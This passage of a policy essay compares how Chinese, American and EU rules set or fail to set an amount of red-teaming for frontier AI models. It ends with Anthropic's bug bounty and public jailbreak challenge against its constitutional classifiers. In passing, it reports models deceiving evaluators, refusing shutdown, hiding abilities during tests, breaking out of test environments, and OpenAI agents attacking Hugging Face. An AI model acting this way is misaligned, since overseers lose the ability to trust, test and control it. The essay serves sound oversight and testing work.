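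The 2024 document mentioned some of these dangers outside the list. TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The document set no minimum number of test questions for these dangers, and the national standard leaves the passage out.

TC260 has since covered some of these risks in a separate series of frameworks. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee released the third edition on 14 September 2026, after editions in 2024 and 2025. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that self-improving systems might develop beyond human control. One of its five principles includes preventing loss of control. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험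 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, says that the framework also discusses models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down, and that it grades risks on five levels. The commentary also says that national standards are supposed to put the framework into practice. Quotas for these risks could therefore still follow.

Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, describes a Chinese policy from May 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun to draft a national standard for agent safety, which would be mandatory, unlike GB/T 45654-2025.

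Its drafters will probably need a different unit from the test question. An agent may break out of its test environment through hundreds of small actions that each look harmless alone. To test for this, an inspector would have to give the agent a long task and watch it work. A quota would then have to specify the number, length and difficulty of such tasks.

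## United States laws and technical standards: red-teaming required without an amount

The main American rules for frontier models don't set quotas of test questions, as China's do. In 2023 a presidential order required developers to report their red-teaming results and left the details to a standards agency, but the next president revoked it. Several states have since passed laws requiring developers to describe how they assess their models, and Illinois will make the largest developers pay for a yearly audit. The many numbers in these laws only determine which companies are covered, how fast they must report an accident, and how large a fine can be.

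### The 2023 order and its reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), in October 2023. OpenAI quotes the core of the order's definition of red-teaming, but the full definition is looser. Under it, red-teaming "often" takes place in a controlled environment and is "most often" done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Security specialists normally use the term more narrowly, to mean imitating real attacks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that the order's definition doesn't necessarily require adversarial attacks. A developer that put a fixed list of questions to its model could arguably have called that red-teaming.

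The order did set a computing threshold for its reporting duty, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Their developers had to give the government the results of "relevant" red-team tests, based on guidance that NIST was to write within 270 days. Until that guidance existed, they had to report any red-teaming they had done in four areas: making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

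The provision required companies to report red-teaming results but didn't require them to do any red-teaming, so a company that had done none in the four areas had no results to report.

The Commerce Department then drafted a rule to make the reporting routine. Under the proposal, published in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), companies would tell the department every quarter about large training runs planned for the next six months. Officials would send each company questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and 7 days to clarify one. The questions had to cover red-teaming results but could go further, so officials could have asked how many hours the testers worked and who they were. They could not have required a minimum amount of testing, because the rule only let them collect information. The answers would have been confidential.

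The proposal's only figure in hours is an estimate of the paperwork. The department expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on its survey, and it thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two-thirds of the 500 hours of testing in the invented law discussed earlier.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the proposed rule.

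### Voluntary testing since 2025

Federal policy has since moved back towards testing, but does not require it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. This alarmed officials, and President Trump signed a new order in June. The order relies on voluntary cooperation. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that rules out using the order's testing framework as authority for mandatory licensing.

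The new order does set a time limit for government testing, which is to take place within 30 days of a model's public release, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. An earlier version allowed 90 days, and industry leaders had reportedly pushed for 14. Thirty days is little more than a third of the 12 weeks that a red-team attack on a European bank must last. The limit also covers only the timing of the review, so officials could do a great deal of testing in that window or hardly any.

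A White House accord with AI companies, from September 2026, is voluntary too.

### Three state laws

The binding rules are now state laws. California's SB 53 came first, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. All three apply to models above the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table draws on a law firm's briefing, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which lists no minimum amount of testing for any of the three laws.

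| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use of outside assessors | Developer describes its approach | Developer describes its approach | Developer describes its approach |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
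| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The final text of California's SB 53, reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 53*, 2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying mitigations, and using third parties to assess both the risks and the mitigations. The provisions on the framework don't mention red-teaming. A developer could comply with the part about third parties by writing that it brings in outside assessors when it considers them useful. Latham & Watkins call this part "a self-described policy commitment".

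The developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new model. The report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The last item is the closest the law comes to measuring effort, but the law gives no unit for "extent". One developer could report 300 person-hours with access to a helpful-only model, while another could report only the names of two firms.

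California's legislature seems to have wanted more than this. In its findings, it says that not all developers report consistently and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". SB 53 standardises the report's headings but lets each developer decide what to write under them.

A figure can still become binding if the developer puts it in its own framework. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks and forbids materially false statements about doing so, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that promised 500 hours of red-teaming and did 200 would therefore be in breach, but if it had promised only "appropriate testing", 200 hours or even 20 would probably be enough. This gives developers a reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks. A developer can also remove a number later, as long as it publishes the new version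 and a justification within 30 days.

The fines add little pressure. The maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

### An audit against the developer's own promises

Illinois goes further than the other two states. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large developer to hire a third party each year from 2028 to check its compliance. The X Radio, a local news site, reports that lawmakers delayed this requirement from 2027 and clarified the auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit after several groups, including Anthropic and the state's emergency agency, raised concerns.

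The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. This requirement is weaker than Europe's for bank testers, who need a set number of years of experience and previous assignments. Latham & Watkins still expect a shortage of candidates, because financial auditors often don't know AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

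The Act bars an audit if the developer or the auditor has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The Act's definitions don't include "financial interest", which could matter for firms that already sell red-teaming. For example, Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* reports that Haize Labs has tested models for OpenAI for a fee and counts Anthropic among its customers. Its chief executive, Leonard Tang, told the outlet that third-party testers should be free of any conflict of interest. The Illinois attorney general may have to decide whether a history of fees amounts to a financial interest.

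The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains the framework and reporting duties, but doesn't have to attack the model. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as a check that companies comply "with their own standards".

A developer that promises a specific amount of red-teaming could get a worse audit report than one that makes a vague promise and tests far less. For example, one developer might promise in its framework to test each model "in proportion to the risk", while another promises 500 person-hours of external red-teaming before each release. The first then commissions 40 hours for its next model, and the second commissions 450. An honest auditor may have to report the second developer's missing 50 hours as a material deviation, with an explanation and recommendations. The same auditor could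 find nothing wrong at the first developer unless it was willing to argue that 40 hours was out of proportion to the risk, and the Act gives no figure to support that argument.

The audit should still catch some failures. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer has published and any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor could discover, for example, that a developer claiming 500 hours of red-teaming had logged only 200. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises, which would make it hard to review thousands of test conversations.

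The public gets a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The report must describe the auditor's method and the information it reviewed, but a reader could still learn very little about how the red-teamers worked.

### California's verifiers and auditors

Two California laws from September 2026 instead deal with the people who do the checking. One of them, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations that assess AI models. A press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, lists three requirements for these organisations: appropriate expertise, credible methods, and independence from the companies they assess. The list doesn't include an amount of testing. The state must certify the organisations by January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the site of McNerney's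 office.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. LegiList's *AB 1405*, a summary from before the bill became law, mentions a rule about companies that employed the auditor in the 12 months before the audit.

SB 813 could make verifiers more independent in their contracts and ownership, but they may still depend on developers if testing is expensive. The article on the site of Sen. McNerney's office also describes an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A verifier that can't afford such a bill has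 to ask the developer for help or do less testing.

Business groups opposed AB 1405 because nobody had set standards for AI auditing. Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". She argued that there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors and that a registry without them would promote inconsistent audits. Her concern about quality is reasonable, but waiting might not help, since standards for a profession usually develop out of its practice. SB 813 tries to address this by convening working groups to identify safety standards.

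### What a technical standard would have to settle

The 2023 order and the state laws both rely on technical standards for detail. The order directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, including procedures. The state laws are less direct, and in California and Illinois they require a developer to describe how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices.

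A developer could cite guidance from NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the red-teaming part of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI, or the red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Such documents don't bind an American developer by themselves, and a company can describe how it incorporates a standard without promising to follow it. But if a developer did commit to a standard in its framework, the state could hold it to that commitment, so a number in the standard could become enforceable without a new law.

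Tang, whose company would gain from stricter requirements, told Sherwood News in 2024 that NIST's risk framework was "very underspecified" and not concrete about what to test for. A red-teaming standard concrete enough for an auditor would have to specify at least who belongs on the team, how long they work, what they cover, and when they may stop.

Stopping is probably the hardest of these. Instead of fixing a total, a standard could require testers to continue until they have gone, say, 100 hours without a new finding. A model with many flaws would then get more testing than one with few, which seems right, and an auditor could check the logs for the last 100 hours. But a team that doesn't look very hard would also finish sooner, so the rule would need requirements for skill or independence, and perhaps a minimum total.

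### Fast change as a reason for leaving amounts open

California's legislature gives some reasons for flexible rules in its findings: the technology is changing quickly, smaller companies behind the frontier should not carry the same burden, and developers should take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A single number of red-teaming hours fits these aims badly, because a model with little knowledge of biology needs only a brief check for weapons risks, while one close to a dangerous threshold may need months.

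Red-teaming methods also change, so testers who met a quota with known attacks could badly underestimate the danger, as the agent-hijacking tests described earlier showed. Automated tools can also make a quota of hours outdated.

Yet lawmakers accepted a fixed number for computing power, where the same objections apply. Training methods improve, so a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today may take fewer next year, and computing power is only a rough guide to danger. When the Commerce Department proposed its rule, it noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold. Three states have adopted the figure, presumably because a company can calculate it and a regulator can check it.

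The 2023 order set an initial threshold of 10^26 and directed the Commerce Secretary to define the threshold and update it regularly so that it would not become outdated. A regulator could revise a minimum amount of red-teaming in the same way, perhaps once a year and separately for each type of risk. Although fast change is a good reason to keep the number out of the statute, it is therefore a much weaker reason to set no minimum.

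### Proving that a developer tested too little

Under the state laws, an attorney general could act against a developer that published no framework, ignored the one it had, or lied about its tests. The main objection to open-ended duties, that nobody can show a breach, is therefore only partly true of these laws.

It would be hard to prove that a developer tested too little. If a developer promises only "appropriate" testing, spends ten hours on red-teaming and reports this honestly, it has not fallen short of any minimum in the framework and reporting provisions, even if its model later helps someone carry out an attack. Victims might sue for negligence, but the court would have to decide how much testing was enough, with little to guide it besides other developers' practice.

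That practice is hard to establish while developers choose their own units. A modest change would be to leave the amount open but require developers to publish it. The transparency report could have fields for person-hours, number of testers, access level, attack budget and domains covered, each split between internal and external testers. Illinois already requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format to make their claims easier to verify. The ban on false statements would apply to the figures. Some developers would no doubt pad their hours with repeated prompts, as the first of the two teams did earlier. An auditor could at least notice this by comparing the logs with the published figures, which she can't do with the word "appropriate".

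## The European Union code: twenty business days and qualified testers

Unlike the American state laws, European Union law requires adversarial testing of frontier models. A code of practice gives developers a length of time for evaluations, qualifications for testers and a definition of independence. The first two are examples rather than minimums, so a developer can depart from them without necessarily breaking a rule.

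### Article 55 and its code of practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", currently models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts GPT-4, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among them. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Under that wording, a developer that did no adversarial testing would clearly be in breach, but one that did an afternoon of it and kept a record might not be.

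Until the EU has a harmonised standard, developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. Those who don't follow the code must show compliance by other adequate means, which the European Commission assesses. The Commission published the code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, fills in the article's details.

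Article 55 reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, so CSET seems to overstate the code's effect when it says that signing brings one. Samwald and colleagues state that following the chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could therefore still find that a signatory tested too little.

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must do a full assessment before putting a model on the market. They also run lighter checks at chosen points during a model's life, and these needn't meet the requirements that Appendix 3 sets for full evaluations.

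### The requirements in Appendix 3

In the chapter, Samwald and colleagues list red-teaming as one of several examples of evaluation methods, along with question sets, benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. Most of Appendix 3 applies to all of these methods.

The appendix first requires rigour, meaning that results must be accurate in the test setting, hold up outside it, and be reproducible. A developer can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and a rule that keeps test data out of training. China's standard has no such rule.

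Evaluators must also work hard to bring out everything a model can do, which the code calls elicitation. They might give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. They must reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities during a test, and their elicitation must at least match that of the "misuse actors" in the developer's risk scenarios. This is about as close as Appendix 3 comes to setting an amount of effort. If a scenario involves a criminal group with skilled programmers, a tester who types in prompts by hand for a day won't meet the requirement. But the developer writes the scenarios, and one with only unskilled attackers can justify much weaker tests.

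The code also requires developers to test safeguards "under adversarial pressure", for example with jailbreaks or with extra training that removes refusals. How broad and deep the testing is depends on how much the decision to release the model relies on those safeguards. A model that knows too little biology to help with a weapon needs little testing of its biology filters, but one that would be dangerous without them should be tested much more deeply, because the developer's case for releasing it rests on them. This gives the AI Office a reasonable argument against a developer that spends ten hours red-teaming such a model, even though the rule sets no numerical minimum. An American attorney general would struggle to make the same argument under the state laws.

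Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Samwald and colleagues give three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

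None of these requires a tester to have broken a safeguard. Somebody who has found a dozen universal jailbreaks but has no degree or publications would have to argue that those jailbreaks count as equivalent experience. The European bank rules do require testers to have worked on earlier attacks.

Teams also need adequate access, which can include access to the model's internal activations, raw outputs and written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They should get relevant information, such as past test results and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Computing budgets, staffing and engineering support must also be "adequate", but the appendix gives no figures for any of them.

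### Twenty business days as an example

The appendix requires developers to give teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, as appropriate for the risk and the method. Samwald and colleagues add, as an example, that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and methods.

The code does not set a minimum of 20 business days, because the words "at least" are part of an example. A developer that allows ten days for one evaluation can argue that the evaluation falls outside the "most" in that example. This is harder to argue if the developer allows ten days for every evaluation, since it would be claiming that all of them are exceptions. A new and difficult method may need more than 20 days, so a developer that stopped at 20 could fall short.

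The 20 days aren't specifically for red-teaming either. A team could spend them all on a benchmark. Even in a red-teaming exercise, the 20 days include preparation and analysis, so if each takes a week, the team has ten days left to attack the model.

The clause also doesn't specify the size of the team, so two developers could both follow the example and differ tenfold in effort. One person working full time for 20 business days puts in 160 hours, while ten people put in 1,600. The 500 hours in the invented law would take about three people over the same period.

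AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluation, uses the same number. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, includes a list of testing periods that quotes AEF-1: at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for the various stages of an evaluation of "substantially novel systems". "Necessary" is stronger than the code's "appropriate", but here it applies only to substantially novel systems. A developer could argue that a modest update to an existing model doesn't qualify and that a week is enough. An evaluator who gets five days can cite AEF-1 and the code in a negotiation, but can't prove a breach from the number alone because both leave room for judgement.

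### A quantified attacker

The chapter's rules against theft are more specific. Developers must protect a model's weights and infrastructure, and must state which attackers their security can withstand. These must include "non-state external threats", which Samwald and colleagues define as operations roughly comparable to those of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but start without access to the target.

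If "several months" means three, ten people working 160 hours a month would put in 4,800 hours. A team of three evaluators working for 20 business days would put in 480.

The definition describes the attackers that the defences must withstand, but it doesn't require a developer to hire ten professionals to test them. On testing, the security rules call for "frequent red-teaming as appropriate", which is as vague as anything in Appendix 3. Still, the drafters described an attacker's team, time and budget in a document for the whole industry, and they could have done the same for people who try to misuse a model through its ordinary interface. One candidate is Clymer and colleagues' novice, who has less than $30,000 and more than two weeks to spend.

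A figure like this would fix the flaw in the elicitation rule, because a developer could no longer choose a weak attacker for its scenarios. But a novice can copy an expert's jailbreak, so the code would probably have to describe both the most capable person likely to publish a jailbreak and the person likely to use one.

### How long external evaluators get

Developers sometimes report how long outside evaluators had with a model before its release. The table is based on miclchen's list, which draws on evaluators' reports and on system cards, the documents developers publish with new models. Some entries may contain errors, because Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it. Miclchen advises readers to consult the originals. The last column converts each period to weekdays.

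| Model | Evaluator | Reported period | What the period measures | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access until evaluations ended | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier version | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Most of the work | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Work | 10 to 15 |
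| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Work | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days | Access before launch | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Work | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Work | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | Access, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | 5 |
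| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Not stated | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | Access | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | Work on two early versions | 6 |

None of these periods reaches 20 business days, and the UK institute's time with Claude Opus 4.6 is less than a sixth of that. (The two figures for o3 and o4-mini come from OpenAI and METR respectively. They agree if OpenAI was counting working days.)

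The GPT-5 entry changes if one counts days of access instead of days of work. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025, four weeks (20 weekdays) before the release on 7 August. It gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August and described its evaluation as taking three weeks. A developer could report the same exercise as 15 or 20 business days, and only 20 matches the example in the code.

The amount of work done per day of access can also vary widely. The American centre had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week and may have spent only two or three days red-teaming it. Microsoft assigned more than 70 experts to red-team GPT-5. If each had worked for two days, they would have put in at least 1,120 hours, more than twice as much as three people working full time for 20 days. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, though, so the exercise could hardly count as independent.

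Other figures suggest that some evaluators get longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), based partly on a survey of companies, gives the longest continuous access each developer had granted: two to three weeks for OpenAI, three to five for Google DeepMind and more than five for xAI. Only xAI's answer clearly exceeded 20 business days, but outsiders cannot check it because xAI did not name its evaluators. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had disclosed nothing about external testing before release.

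Short periods don't prove that developers are ignoring the code. The code gives 20 days as an example, a developer's own staff may spend months on a model, and outside evaluators can prepare tests before they get access and analyse results afterwards. miclchen warns that many developers never publish a duration, so the list may not be typical. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so the models in the first four rows of the table don't have to comply yet.

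A short window can still leave an evaluator unable to give a formal assessment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. The model came out on 5 February. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. A rule that counted external evaluators by name would still have credited Anthropic for using Apollo.

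### Independence and its two exceptions

Signatories must test a model themselves and also have qualified independent external evaluators test it. Samwald and colleagues use the strict definition of independence given earlier, which rules out financial, operational and management dependence on the developer or its associated companies. The definition also calls for contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect the evaluator's conclusions.

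External evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of access, information, time and resources as internal teams, so the example of 20 business days also applies to them. The developer may not store or analyse their prompts and the model's answers without their permission. This protects their methods, but the developer may then have no logs to prove how much work the evaluators did.

After release, the rules on publication are fairly strong. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. They also can't retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not misusing personal data.

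A developer can skip external evaluation before release in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Its scores on simple benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must not see any materially different way it could cause harm. This spares minor models a full examination. But the reference can be a model that was on the market before July 2025, if there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model could therefore skip external testing because it is similar to an older model that was never externally tested.

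The other exception applies when a developer searches for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The search must start early, and Samwald and colleagues suggest a public call that stays open for 20 business days, the same period given as an example for the evaluation itself. If the search fails, the developer doesn't have to postpone the release until an evaluator is available, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

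This exception makes the definition of independence awkward to enforce. If the AI Office reads the definition strictly and rules out every firm that earns money from the developer, fewer evaluators qualify, and more developers can truthfully report that they couldn't find a qualified one. A lenient reading would lead to more external testing, but by people with more reason to please the developer.

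### Signatories and the AI Office's first months

Most of the leading Western developers have signed. As of September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, isn't on the list, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those three still have to comply with Article 55 if their models pose systemic risk, but they don't have to follow the code's terms on independence or its 20 business days.

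On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It began demanding documents within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests covered safety, security, post-release monitoring and independent external evaluations, while another asked more than 30 companies about their training data. If the answers on evaluations are inadequate, the AI Office may run its own tests of the model.

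Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, from the news site Arab48 (2026), reports that the answers from more than 30 companies concern safety and security. It also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke of guidance to companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time this needs. Such guidance could bring the 20 days closer to a requirement or replace them with another figure.

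After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recall seems an unlikely response to a developer that gave its evaluators twelve days instead of twenty. A request for more testing would be more proportionate.

The AI Office should be able to learn much about effort without an investigation. Before release, signatories send it a report that describes the access and other resources given to internal and external evaluators and how they ran the tests, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The first of the two teams described earlier ran 400 old prompts 25 times each. Five samples probably wouldn't reveal that repetition, because there is about a 98 percent chance that all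 five would have different prompts. The AI Office may ask for more, and a sample of 100 would contain about a dozen pairs with the same prompt.

The public learns much less. CSET criticises the chapter because developers have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outside researchers may therefore find it easier to compare developers using the few figures in their system cards than using anything the code requires them to write.

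### Evaluators that developers choose and pay

The code lets the developer choose its external evaluators and doesn't forbid paying them. Whether a paid evaluator can be independent depends partly on what counts as "financial dependence". A firm that gets 80 percent of its income from one developer surely depends on it and one that gets 2 percent probably doesn't, but the definition sets no threshold between them. Forbidding all payment would leave the work to governments, charities and academics with grants, so the exception for developers whose search for evaluators fails would apply more often.

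Letting developers choose their evaluators may be a bigger problem than having developers pay them. Even if each contract is small and the fee doesn't depend on the result, an evaluator that embarrasses one developer may worry about getting work from the others. Unlike the bank rules, the code has no step for the authority to block a developer's choice. The AI Office could address this by assigning evaluators from a pool and having developers pay into a common fund, but it would need to ensure that the pool had enough experts in fields such as virology.

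Control over conclusions is a separate test from payment, and some existing arrangements might fail it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind pays its external evaluators for their time and lets them choose their methods, but Google DeepMind's own experts then rate the severity of the harmful outputs and write the reports. OpenAI approves what its assessors publish, though METR did publish its full GPT-5 report. OpenAI also summarises assessors' findings in its system cards, and it lets them check the facts but has the final say over the text. A developer could defend such reviews as protection for trade secrets, which the code allows, but a review that changed the evaluator's conclusions would be harder to defend.

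The AI Office has started working on the definition. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clarifications and raised concerns, including about how to score financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. The Commission had picked participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some may later be scored under the system they commented on. If the scores were published, a developer could no longer easily claim that it had found no qualified evaluator.

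A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether such access should be continuous, fixed-term or periodic, what evaluators may publish, and who should grade them. It also asks about cooling-off periods and rotation. An evaluator who spends a year inside a company will learn far more than one who gets three working days, but she may also become attached to the people whose work she has to criticise. Rotation would limit that attachment, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company's models and safeguards work.

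## Hours reported by developers: Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer can publish how much red-teaming it did even where the law sets no amount. Anthropic has published its hours several times for its "constitutional classifiers", which screen both the requests a model receives and its answers, so outsiders can compare the hours with what the testers found. To build the classifiers, Anthropic writes a list of rules, the "constitution", on what the model may and may not discuss. A language model then writes examples of permitted and prohibited content, and the classifiers learn from them.

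### A bounty that nobody won in full

The first large test was a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants. It counts 183 of those invited as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The testers received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and looked for a single method that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten. An answer passed if a language model judged that it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The top reward was $15,000, with less for partial success.

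The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and filed 113 reports. None passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is probably well below what an experienced security tester could earn elsewhere.

One report at first seemed to pass on everything. Anthropic traced it to a deployment fault that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues therefore don't count it against the classifiers, though a real attacker could still benefit from such a fault.

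The grading also had weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grader, and that some passing answers would have been of little use to an attacker. The pass mark was therefore arguably too lenient, which makes the testers' failure to reach it on all ten questions stronger evidence that the safeguards worked. But the testers also spent some of the 4,720 hours trying to beat the grader instead of the safeguards.

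The larger problem was that nobody could have used the system. It refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. A filter that blocks every request would survive any number of hours of red-teaming, so a figure for hours means little without a refusal rate beside it. (China's standard deals with this by testing for over-refusal separately.)

Anthropic then built a more practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports that 4.4 percent of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against a model with the new classifiers, compared with 86 percent without them. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a fixed set of prompts. The 4,720 hours of human effort were spent testing the impractical prototype, so a developer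 that cited them in support of the new version would be citing tests of a different system.

### A public demonstration with a different result

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a model protected by constitutional classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 people took part, held more than 300,000 chats and spent a total of about 3,700 hours.

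Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The two tests took a fairly similar number of hours in total, but the bounty produced no universal jailbreak and the demonstration produced one. Time per person doesn't explain the difference, since the bounty's active testers averaged about 26 hours each and the demonstration's participants about 11. The demonstration used different questions, and its classifiers may have been less strict. Its participants also had an automated grader that told them whether an answer was good enough, while bounty testers mostly got feedback once, after filing a report, and could then try again. Quick feedback presumably makes each hour more useful to an attacker.

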